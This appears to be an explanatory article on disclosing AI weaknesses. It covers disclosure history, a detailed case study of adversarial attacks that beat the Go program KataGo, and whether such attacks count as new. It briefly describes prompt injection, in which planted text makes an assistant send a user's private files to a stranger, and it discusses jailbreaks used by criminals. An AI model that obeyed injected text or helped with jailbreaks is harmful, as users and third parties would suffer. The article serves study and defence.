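# Does publishing an AI weakness change the risk to its users? Discovery, rediscovery and how communities respond

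## What does it mean to make an AI weakness public?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling other people about a flaw in a computer system so that someone can repair it or guard against it. It developed around ordinary software in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, where the failing system may be a spam filter, a chatbot or a program that plays a board game. One example is the Go program KataGo, in which researchers found serious misjudgements from 2022 on. A person who finds such a failure has to decide whom to tell, how much and when. Users who hear that someone can make the system fail have to judge whether they are in more danger than before.

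### Weakness, attack and incident

A weakness is a consistent way in which an AI system fails, whether or not anyone exploits it. For example, a spam filter might let through nearly every message whose text is inside a picture. A single missed message doesn't show a weakness, because every spam filter lets some spam through. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that reporting one missed message helps little, since the developer expects mistakes and can at most add the message to the training data. Even reports of thousands of missed messages may change little if the misses have no pattern in common.

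An attack is a repeatable method for causing the failure on purpose. For the spam filter, it would be a routine that turns any advertisement into a picture the filter lets through. Cattell and colleagues think a report becomes valuable at about this point, when it describes an easy way around the filter. If someone then opens one of those messages and pays a fake invoice, that is an incident. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system of reporting AI flaws, limits the term "incident" to real events that have led to harm, loss or a breach of policy.

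Any of these can occur without the others. A weakness can exist in a system for years before anyone builds an attack on it, and an incident can happen without an attacker, as when the filter throws away a hospital's appointment letter.

Security specialists mostly use the narrower term "vulnerability". *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between finders and software makers since 1988. Many AI failures fall outside this definition. For example, a hiring model that marks down one group of applicants violates no security policy in the usual sense. Cattell and colleagues proposed the broader word "flaw" for that reason. "Weakness" covers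 both security vulnerabilities and these other failures.

### The parties

The finder discovers the weakness. The developer builds the system, and the operator runs it for others. When a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the bank is the operator, the company that trained the underlying model is the developer, and the bank's customer is the user. An attacker tries to make the system fail for some purpose. Third parties never chose the system and may not know it exists. They include job applicants whose applications a model ranks and people who receive fraudulent emails that a chatbot wrote.

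One person can hold several of these positions. Someone who downloads a Go program and runs it at home is both its user and its operator. Software terminology also blurs the two roles. CERT/CC's *Terms and Definitions* treats the "deployer", the party who must install a repair, as the same role that the international standards on disclosure call the "user". This fits a company that installs its own updates, but it fits poorly for a chatbot's customer, who has nothing to install and often no way to learn that anything needs repair.

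The operator also matters because a product's safety depends partly on how it is set up. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from an instance of it, like a model of car from a particular car. A weakness in the product may do no harm in an instance that is set up differently, and a careless setup can make an instance of a sound product unsafe. With AI, the setup can largely determine how much harm is possible. A language model (the kind of system behind chatbots, which produces text in reply to text) can do far more damage with access to a company's mailbox than on a recipe site. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that people who test AI by attacking it focus too much on the model and too little on the surrounding system and its users.

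### Risk to a user

The practical risk to a user is the chance of harm multiplied by its size:

risk = probability of harm × size of harm

If a shop's chatbot exposes each customer to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £500 in a year, the risk is 50 pence per customer per year. If publication attracts enough attackers to triple that chance, the risk rises to £1.50, even though the chatbot has not changed. A warning can also lower the risk if customers stop giving the chatbot their card details. Multiplying the chance of a loss by its size has a known limitation, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing £500,000 also comes to 50 pence, yet few people would regard the two risks as equal.

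The probability is usually the hardest part to estimate. It requires a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access and skill, and for what gain. For example, a weakness that only a criminal group with its own copy of the model could exploit may pose almost no risk to a user whom no such group would target. Developers often judge the threat to be smaller than it is. CERT/CC found that makers of internet-connected household devices badly underestimated how hostile the outside world would be, and it expected AI developers to make the same mistake.

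One way users can be harmed is by an attack through the AI system, which with language models usually means prompt injection. An attacker plants text in material the system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows it as if the user had written it. An assistant with access to private files could send them to a stranger without the user making a mistake or noticing anything odd.

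A user can also rely on a wrong output without any attacker being involved. Cattell and colleagues imagine a model that an independent auditor has certified as free of demographic bias, but that later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group have been relying on a false assurance. Disclosure protects them directly because they can change how they use the model before any repair exists.

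Governments worry most about misuse by others, which usually begins with a jailbreak, an input that makes a language model give help it was trained to refuse. The person who enters it gets the help they wanted, so the harm generally falls on other people, who may never have used a chatbot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

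Finally, users can lose the service. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that an alleged jailbreak, limited to help with cyberattacks, led the US government to shut off access to Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, days after its launch in 2026. Customers lost the model whether or not anybody had attacked them. Withdrawing a model may make third parties safer, but it leaves every customer who depended on it worse off, so it is always necessary to specify who bears "the risk".

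### Silence, coordination or immediate publication

Someone who finds an AI weakness can keep quiet about it or make it public. In coordinated disclosure, they tell the developer first and publish after a repair or an agreed delay. In what security people call full disclosure, they publish everything at once, whether or not they tell the developer.

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out people's reasons for keeping a weakness secret or publishing it. Those who favour silence hope that malicious people will not find the weakness on their own, and developers also want to avoid bad press. It is hard to tell whether silence works, because the cases in which it was tried are not public. Supporters of full disclosure want users to see the whole problem, defend themselves and press the developer to act, and they want other researchers to be able to confirm the finding. Disclosure can also be partial,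 as when a developer warns only its own customers, or a finder warns everyone but withholds the technical detail an attacker would need.

Coordinated disclosure came out of a long dispute over these options. In its early years CERT/CC published cautiously, and many system administrators found its advisories too vague to act on. The mailing list Bugtraq was created in response. Synack's *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of the hackers who built the security industry, describes a post that supplied what a 1993 CERT advisory had left out. A mathematician at the University of Florida replied that it held "exactly the information I wanted to see without a bunch of legal noise". A 1999 article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, defended full disclosure on the grounds that its only purpose was to give security-minded people the knowledge to judge their own risks and act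 on them.

Opponents of full disclosure thought it helped attackers. *CERT to disclose software flaws* (Lemos, 2000) reported a speech in which the security expert Marcus Ranum said that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning unskilled attackers who run tools that others have written. Elias Levy, whose company ran a disclosure mailing list, replied that some developers would not fix a flaw until they saw proof that someone could exploit it. Events at the time gave some support to both views. In early October 2000, a Bulgarian researcher, Georgi Guninski, gave Microsoft 24 hours' notice before publishing a flaw in its web browser.

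In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing every weakness reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish sooner if attackers were already exploiting the weakness, and later if the repair meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It would never distribute working attack code, on the ground that such code helps few people and harms many. CERT/CC justified the policy partly by arguing that, without a dependable route to publication, people who discover flaws often feel they have to publish them themselves to make the developer act.

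Christey and Wysopal (2002) drafted a standard procedure, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, for the internet's technical standards body, but the draft lapsed. Developers and finders disagreed over the word "responsible", since developers objected to publishing a flaw without a repair and finders objected to leaving it unrepaired. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced the word with "coordinated", which CERT/CC now prefers too.

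Supporters of coordinated disclosure agreed on the term but not on what it required. CERT/CC's 2000 policy set a deadline for the developer. Microsoft's version had no deadline and required details to wait until the developer had had the chance to offer a tested remedy, with earlier publication justified only if attacks were already under way. Microsoft argued that exploitation becomes much more likely once details are out, citing ten years of its own experience but no figures. Two people who favour coordinated disclosure can therefore disagree about what should happen when a developer does nothing for six months.

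### How AI weaknesses differ from software bugs

A typical software bug is a mistake in code that a person wrote, so an engineer can find the faulty lines, change them and check that the fault has gone. An AI model's behaviour comes from the data it was trained on, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the resulting weaknesses are often harder to pin down, though they can still be easy to exploit.

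Part of the difficulty is that the behaviour is probabilistic. The same input can succeed on one try and fail on the next, so a single output, good or bad, proves little. Cattell and colleagues write that such a model has no distinct "exploited" and "non-exploited" states, and that a claim about it has to meet a statistical standard. The threat model has to include how many attempts an attacker gets, because an attack that rarely works can still succeed over many tries. If an attack works 3 times in 100, a user who encounters the same situation once will probably never notice it, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

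Models also share weaknesses. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness in every classifier (a system that sorts inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker could alter an input so that the classifier put it in the wrong category. Whom should CERT/CC have told? The inventors of the method had deployed nothing, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. Longpre and colleagues describe a milder version of the same problem among today's general-purpose models, where one flaw may affect several companies' systems while each company keeps to itself the reports it receives. A finder who tells one developer may leave the users of the others no safer. (A "universal" jailbreak, in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's usage, is something else: one that works across many kinds of harmful request, whether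 or not it carries over to other models.)

Most consumer models run on the developer's own servers, and the developer can replace one version with another without the user noticing. This means a repair can reach everyone at once, whereas a person who has downloaded a program keeps the weak copy until they replace it. But Cattell and colleagues note that once the developer has changed the model, outsiders can no longer reproduce the failure. A user who reads about a weakness in March may therefore be unable to tell in April whether it is still there.

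Some weaknesses have no complete repair. The developer may have to retrain the model, redesign it or narrow its purpose, and even then the failure may come back in another form. People disagree about how far this applies to jailbreaks. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for them, saying that the fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers can usually block a jailbreak once they know of it, and can sometimes block a whole class from a few examples. Yet they also report research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it examined. The two positions can be reconciled, since a developer can fix each jailbreak it learns of and still have a model in which people keep finding new ones. This is a problem for coordinated disclosure, which assumes that a repair will eventually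 make publication safe. For some AI weaknesses that may never happen, which leaves the finder and the developer to agree on a delay with no natural end.

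## What was found in the Go program KataGo, and how did players react?

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In November 2022, a group of researchers published two attacks on it, several weeks apart, both of which let a very weak player win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives the final account. The case is easy to follow because nearly everything happened in public. Anyone can download the program and replay the games, and its developer answered questions on Go forums. Players argued about the findings as they came out, most fully in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server (OGS).

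### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group and share liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones.

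A group becomes permanently safe, or "alive", when it surrounds two separate holes, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but can't fill either, because a stone placed there would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two eyes nor join a living group is "dead", even though its stones are still on the board. When two groups without two eyes block each other's escape, the players enter a capturing race, in which each tries to fill the other's liberties first. The group with more liberties usually wins.

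A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets a point for every stone of theirs on the board and for every empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets extra points for moving second, 6.5 in the researchers' games. Before counting the score, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. If they can't agree, they play on.

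Programs often play under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which leave out this agreement about dead stones so that a computer can do the scoring. Every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. A player with a single dead enemy stone in a large territory must therefore capture it before the game ends or lose the points for all the empty space around it.

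### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and amateurs and professionals use it as an opponent and to check their own games for mistakes. It learned by playing against itself (self-play) and adjusting its neural network to fit the results. Given a position, the network ranks promising moves and estimates who will win. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's technology blog, an early KataGo matched Facebook's program ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training, using about a fiftieth of the computation. The version the researchers attacked was produced after about 57 million training games.

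KataGo normally looks ahead before it moves. It tries a likely move, then a likely reply, and so on, using its network to evaluate each new position. Each position it examines is called a visit. Without this search, KataGo plays the network's preferred move, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it is then about as strong as a top-100 European player. They estimate that it overtakes the best humans by about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating would be more than 600 points above the world's top player's, which corresponds to winning about 97 games in 100.

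Self-play can leave weaknesses in KataGo because the opponent it trains against is itself. That opponent punishes many mistakes, but if KataGo rarely plays into some kind of position and misjudges it, the training games contain little that would correct the error.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

The researchers built a second program, the adversary, and trained it on games against KataGo. They froze KataGo so that it could not learn from its defeats. They limited themselves to what security researchers call grey-box access, which meant they could feed KataGo's network any position and see the output, but did not use the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

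The adversary's training resembled KataGo's own, with two main changes. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play uses its own network for both sides.

The adversary started from random play and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers began with early versions from KataGo's published training history. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games. For the second attack, they then increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

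The resulting adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat the first adversary by more than 250 points and the second by 36.5 and 65.5, according to *Human games*, a page of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked. When the team let the public play the second adversary for a month, its rank settled at about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu and improve towards 1 kyu, then move up from 1 dan, so 17 kyu is a novice's grade.

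The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human, and a human novice beats the adversary. Training rewarded the adversary only for beating KataGo, so it learned moves that work if the opponent overlooks one particular danger and are terrible otherwise. Its losses to novices rule out the possibility that the team had simply found a more efficient way to train a strong Go program. One reservation is that, against people, the adversary still predicted its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped it much.

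### The pass attack

The first adversary takes one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, but scatters stones there that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo is so far ahead in territory that capturing them looks unnecessary, so it passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary then gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for the empty space around the scattered stones.

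Against KataGo without search, the adversary won 1,047 games out of 1,048. Training the adversary took about 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% every time, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by 86.

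The attack failed when KataGo used 32 or more visits of search. At 8 visits the adversary won 15% of its games, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits it won only 8% even with exact simulation. The abstract of the first draft had reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo with 64 visits. Wang and colleagues later redid the tests with settings closer to those of real matches.

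### The argument over scoring

Some players first responded that KataGo had won these games. An early press report was discussed in *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), a thread on the forum Life in 19x19. One poster there thought the researchers had misunderstood how players settle which stones are dead. Another, CDavis7M, joked about having just beaten KataGo because "we were playing Gomoku", a five-in-a-row game on the same kind of board.

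The serious argument behind the joke was that KataGo would win by a huge margin under any rules that people use, because the scattered stones would be removed before the count. A version of KataGo that captured them all first would score no better under those rules and would waste its human opponents' time.

Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained under the rules they used. These were the Tromp-Taylor rules with one change, also included in KataGo's training, that removes enemy stones from territory when the group surrounding it is impossible to capture. KataGo passed before securing its territory to that standard, so the change did not prevent its loss.

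KataGo's training varied the rules from game to game and gave them to the network as part of its input. Wu estimated privately that this set of rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or as much as 10 to 20 per cent counting near-identical variants. Wang and colleagues say no other set was more common. The researchers had switched off KataGo's optional settings that make it pass earlier for the comfort of human opponents.

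Posting as lightvector in the Life in 19x19 thread, Wu called the result valid but "not really of practical interest to Go players", because it required strict computer rules and very little search. That seems right. As the critics said, the pass attack posed no threat to a person playing under ordinary rules. But they were wrong to suggest that KataGo had been playing some other game. It lost under rules that its input specified, and the network had failed to learn what those rules required. FAR AI's *Pass attack* concedes that KataGo's confidence was "in a way" justified, since it could easily have captured most of the stones.

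The researchers then blocked the trick by altering KataGo so that it couldn't pass while it had a legal move outside its own unconditionally safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the altered version. The repair was crude, since KataGo now played on in games that were long decided and blundered in a seki, a standoff in which moving first would hurt either side and the right choice is to pass. But the next adversary would have to win in some other way.

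### The cyclic attack

Training an adversary against the altered KataGo produced the cyclic attack, which doesn't depend on passing or on a scoring rule. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. The ring is usually so big that losing it decides the game.

A Go expert on the team analyzed one such game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20, the adversary started a small square group in one quarter of the board. Any good player would consider this group dead, and KataGo surrounded it. At move 74, the adversary began to build a wall around KataGo's surrounding stones, which by then formed a closed loop with enemy stones both inside and outside it.

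The encirclement took more than 100 moves. Throughout, KataGo could have rescued the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. Move 189 closed the last way out, and KataGo did not recover in the remaining 109 moves.

For most of each of these games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

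More search made KataGo harder to beat, but no practical amount made it safe. Wang and colleagues report these results against the unaltered KataGo, with the adversary using 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

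The last two figures are rough, since 36 wins in 50 games is compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%. Even so, a search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so nobody could use it as a defence in normal play.

The attack tends to succeed or fail completely. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* displays ten games against the altered KataGo at 4,096 visits, of which the adversary won eight. Seven of those wins were by more than 100 points, and the two losses were by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap.

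Search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so if the network misjudges all of them, searching more positions helps little until the search reaches the capture itself. The team took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

An adversary trained against heavier search set its traps further ahead. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it. In games between an earlier adversary and KataGo with less search, the average was 6.4. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

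### A human player copies the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine played against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the online server KGS, where it was the strongest bot available. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring as usual, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

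Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it a head start of three, five and finally nine stones. With nine free stones, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine went on to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, at 100,000 visits each, and won six games out of nine against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, dates Pelrine's victory over KataGo to 2022. However, a link that a forum member posted appears to lead to KGS games from January 2023.

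Pelrine's method was to set up a group for the bot to surround, surround the bot's ring in turn, and secure the capture before the bot began to defend. This takes some skill, because Pelrine also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

The trained adversary was much less adaptable. It won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It had not trained against either program and still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Even those few wins are surprising for such a weak player. Other people have since used cyclic attacks by hand against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

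This threat model is unusual because finding the attack took a lot of computing, but a good player with some game records could then use it. The search took the equivalent of about 2,200 days (roughly six years) on a single high-end graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu thinks the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that in each layer, a point on the board mostly exchanges information with its immediate neighbours. Information about distant stones therefore has to travel in many short steps. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Wu compared this to a game of telephone.

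To count liberties under this constraint, the network could keep a running total that moves along the group. If the count arriving from the east is three and the next stone has one liberty of its own, the count continuing west is four. In a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, every count eventually reaches an end and the totals are correct. In a ring, the count never reaches an end, so it can go round again and add the same liberties a second or third time.

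Suppose a ring has 5 liberties and the enemy group inside it has 7, so the ring will lose the capturing race. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets 10, and the ring looks safe. KataGo then plays elsewhere while the adversary fills the 5 real liberties.

A correct method would be more complicated, and training did little to encourage it. Wu guesses that large rings whose survival is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 1 game in 1,000. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble, because they are extremely common and the network needs only a few layers to take in the whole shape.

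Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When Wu broke the ring but left the other tactical features unchanged, so that the enemy group inside still had no way out, the error went away. Wu illustrated this with three positions. In position A, KataGo's stones formed a complete ring around an enemy group. In B and C, they also surrounded enemy groups but did not form a complete ring. KataGo consistently had trouble with positions like A but had none with positions like B and C.

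The comparison also counts against another explanation. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, someone asked whether KataGo might be treating the inside of the ring as an eye and overlooking the enemy group there. Wu replied that B and C also fit that description, yet KataGo evaluated them correctly.

When a poster in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), another Life in 19x19 thread, suggested that this account was guesswork, Wu replied "Definitely it's not proven!" but described the evidence for it. KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so Wu could see which groups it rated as alive and how that changed with each edit to the position. The big error appeared when Wu added the connection that closed the ring. On LessWrong, Wu was more than 70% confident in the general account.

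Wang and colleagues examined the network's internal signals and found evidence compatible with this explanation. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, enough to complete or break a ring. Two of the 256 channels in the network's 26th layer responded strongly to the difference (a channel is a set of signals covering the whole board). In a control pair, where the ring was broken in both positions, the same channels showed nothing unusual. This links the error to the ring, but it doesn't show that the network is counting liberties.

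It is also unclear how much the convolutional design contributes to the weakness. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged rings. But those programs share both KataGo's style of training and its type of network, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. When one of the paper's authors raised the question on LessWrong, Wu knew of nobody who had tried a different type of network in Go.

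### How players reacted

The OGS thread began in early November 2022, when only the pass attack was known. Its opener worried that players might use a simple trick to beat KataGo bots and climb to ranks they hadn't earned, and asked whether OGS had any defence. A user called shinuito checked how the server would score one of the researchers' games and reported in the sixth post, "The game gets autoscored fine in Chinese rules." The opener then added a note to the first post saying there was no need to worry about rank inflation. Another poster later explained that OGS doesn't offer Tromp-Taylor rules, and that every ruleset it does offer has a stage for removing dead stones.

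The discussion then turned to whether the research was worth anything. One poster wrote that the researchers had "just beat the server, or the ruleset", and described it as "winning on some technicality". The person who started the thread agreed that it wasn't really a win. They wanted to see a "true" attack on KataGo but weren't sure one was possible. Someone else guessed that the paper might be a prank. A few posters said they had come across similar tricks before.

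Press coverage had already begun, with the Ars Technica article that gave the Life in 19x19 thread its name. Wu complained in the thread on 7 November that either the researchers or the journalist had left out the two facts that mattered most to players, the special rules and the lack of search. A week later, a poster called kvasir looked up the public peer reviews and doubted that the conference would accept the paper. It didn't, but another conference, ICML, accepted a much-revised version in 2023.

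On 30 November the person who started the OGS thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, added a second note to the first post, announcing a new version of the paper with "much better adversarial attacks". The new attack was an early, weaker form of the cyclic attack, and it won about 73% of its games against KataGo at 2,048 visits. The thread's tone changed. One poster said that the researchers had received harsh words for the first version, mostly deserved, and that "this is like a redemption story". In the Life in 19x19 thread, a 4-dan amateur went through a sample game and found KataGo's mistakes "very low level". Kvasir ran the same game through a different version of KataGo, which needed around 300,000 playouts (roughly the same as visits) before its score estimate showed the correct winner.

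Posters on OGS tried to copy the attack. One drew diagrams showing how to surround a ring from inside and outside, but added that getting KataGo to build the ring was a separate problem. Another got a KataGo bot to abandon a large group but lost the game after neglecting the rest of the board. Then someone wrote "I did it!" and linked to a win over a KataGo bot that used 50 playouts per move.

This was probably the game that gennan, a Life in 19x19 member, later credited to a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur. Fifty playouts is a small amount of search, so the win is weak evidence about KataGo at full strength. But the player had won under Japanese rules, which people use every day, so the complaint about a technicality no longer applied.

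According to the thread, Wu had begun adding ring positions to KataGo's training by mid-December. Early in 2023, posters in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* shared the result at ten million visits and then Pelrine's win with a nine-stone handicap, both from the researchers' website.

The general press took up the story in February 2023, when the Financial Times reported Pelrine's wins. On 18 February, a Life in 19x19 member who had heard the news through a Go association's mailing list started a thread titled *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. The member offered congratulations and asked which program had lost, because the article didn't make this clear. Gennan answered that it was KataGo, that its creator had been training it against the attack, and that the bots on KGS had presumably not been updated yet.

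In April the Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrated the attack on YouTube. The person who shared the video on the community site MetaFilter, in *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), recalled that some in the Go community had dismissed the first draft because the attack seemed to depend on quirks of one ruleset. The same person recalled that much of the early press coverage had been superficial.

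## When is an attack new, and when is it a known weakness found again?

People who followed computer Go disagreed about how much the researchers who attacked KataGo had discovered. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one poster responded to the pass attack with "Old news!" Wang and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses they described. Both statements could be sincere, because "new" can mean several things.

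Suppose locksmiths have known for years that one model of padlock sometimes springs open when dropped. Then a video shows where to tap the lock so that it opens every time. Locksmiths can truthfully say that the fault is old, but owners and thieves who watch the video still learn something new.

It helps to replace "Is it new?" with five questions that can have different answers:

1. Had anyone seen the failure before?
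2. Did anyone understand its cause?
3. Did anyone have a reliable way to bring it about?
4. How much skill and money did that take?
5. Who knew?

### What people knew about rings

The misjudgement behind the cyclic attack was already known. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had found the same error in several other Go programs. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu dated those tests to "when cyclic group topology weakness was first found, in like 2020 or 2021". Wu was writing from memory in 2023, so the date is approximate, and didn't say who had found the weakness. A MetaFilter member called dfan gave a matching account in *How to Beat Superhuman AIs*, writing that people knew Go programs handled such groups badly but that it wasn't clear anyone could exploit this consistently.

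Wu, KataGo's developer, had described the broader problem even earlier, three years before the cyclic attack. In a 2019 post on the Jane Street blog, Wu called large-scale fights and blind spots for unusual shapes "known weaknesses" of programs that were otherwise superhuman. The post examined one such blind spot, a Go problem from a Japanese collection of 1713 that many players consider the hardest ever composed. As far as Wu knew, every existing program almost completely failed to understand it. Wu trained KataGo for a week on this one problem, starting about 70% of its practice games from positions in it, and KataGo then played it well enough to suggest new moves. Wu ended the post by asking whether there was a more general remedy.

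The discovery of the cause is harder to date. Wu's explanation, that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once, seems to have become public only after the attack. Wu introduced the argument on LessWrong with the words "in retrospect". Before that, people apparently knew about the error but had no settled explanation for it.

Nobody seems to have had a reliable way to bring about the positions KataGo misjudged, which were large rings whose survival was in doubt. Such rings seldom arise on their own. Wu wrote that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years, and that the Go press usually reports it. An opponent who knew only that KataGo misjudged rings would have had to wait a long time for one, whereas the trained adversary produced them on purpose in game after game.

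Knowing a position that a program misplays is much less useful than knowing how to reach it. The KataGo project began with such a position, which one of the researchers, Michael Dennis, had devised. Wang and colleagues show a hand-built board on which Black can always win with the simple strategy of connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40% of the time. No ordinary game would lead to that board, so finding this failure did not provide an attack.

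Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to another group's work, which showed that adding two chosen moves to a game could make KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. They point out that an attacker who could force KataGo to play particular moves might as well force it to resign.

The researchers say they did not know about the ring weakness until they had trained the cyclic adversary. The adversary started from random play, and nobody steered it towards rings. It rediscovered an old failure and, as far as anyone has shown, found the first reliable way to cause it. So Go programmers could not have prevented the attack by keeping quiet about rings.

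### Earlier tricks with passing

The pass attack has more predecessors. The "Old news!" poster claimed to have used the trick against Leela Zero over a year earlier. The post included no game record, so it is weak evidence on its own.

A former moderator of the Online Go Server gave a fuller account in the same thread. A couple of years earlier, a cheater had found a way to make a bot pass too soon and had used it from several accounts. The moderator tried to warn the bot's owner but got no reply for several days. By then a second person was using the same exploit, so the moderator shut down all the related bots. The fix was fairly easy, and the bots returned after a few days.

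The moderator deliberately left out the technical details, so it is impossible to tell how closely the cheat's method resembled the pass attack. The server's stage for removing dead stones would normally defeat the pass attack. Still, at least one person had made a bot pass early on purpose, for gain, and apparently without training a program to do it. The researchers' belief that nobody had exploited these weaknesses before is therefore more plausible for rings than for passing.

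There was also a published precedent for much the same approach as Wang and colleagues later used. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) set out to measure how badly a game-playing program does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Nobody can calculate that opponent's moves exactly in a game as large as Go, so they trained a second program to approximate it, letting it use the target's own network to predict the target's replies. Their target was a replica of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go through self-play. The training took about a day on 68 of Google's specialised AI chips.

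In the game that Timbers and colleagues describe, the exploiting program didn't pass until the board was almost full. The AlphaZero replica, which had predicted a win until then, passed as well and lost. They acknowledged that human players would have removed the dead stones and given the replica the game. Most computer Go software, however, does not remove them.

Their best guess was that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the very start of training and had since forgotten that passing on them loses. The network also rated passing as an unlikely move, so the search didn't examine it until the end of the game. By then there was too little search to overturn the network's evaluation of the position as a certain win.

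This is close to the pass attack, and it appeared in April 2020, two and a half years before the first draft on KataGo. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 version of the work and describe it as concurrent with their own. They report that this version won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They rate AlphaZero with 800 visits as at least equal to a top-200 professional.

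The team that attacked KataGo went further. They chose a program that many people use, and after finding the passing trick, they blocked it and trained again, which led them to the cyclic attack.

Timbers and colleagues also tried their method on chess. It beat an early version of their chess program but failed against versions with more training. They suspected that the exploiting program never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. If so, the failure is weak evidence that the chess program had no weakness. The KataGo team avoided this problem by first training their adversary against weak, early versions of KataGo.

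### The older weaknesses of Go programs

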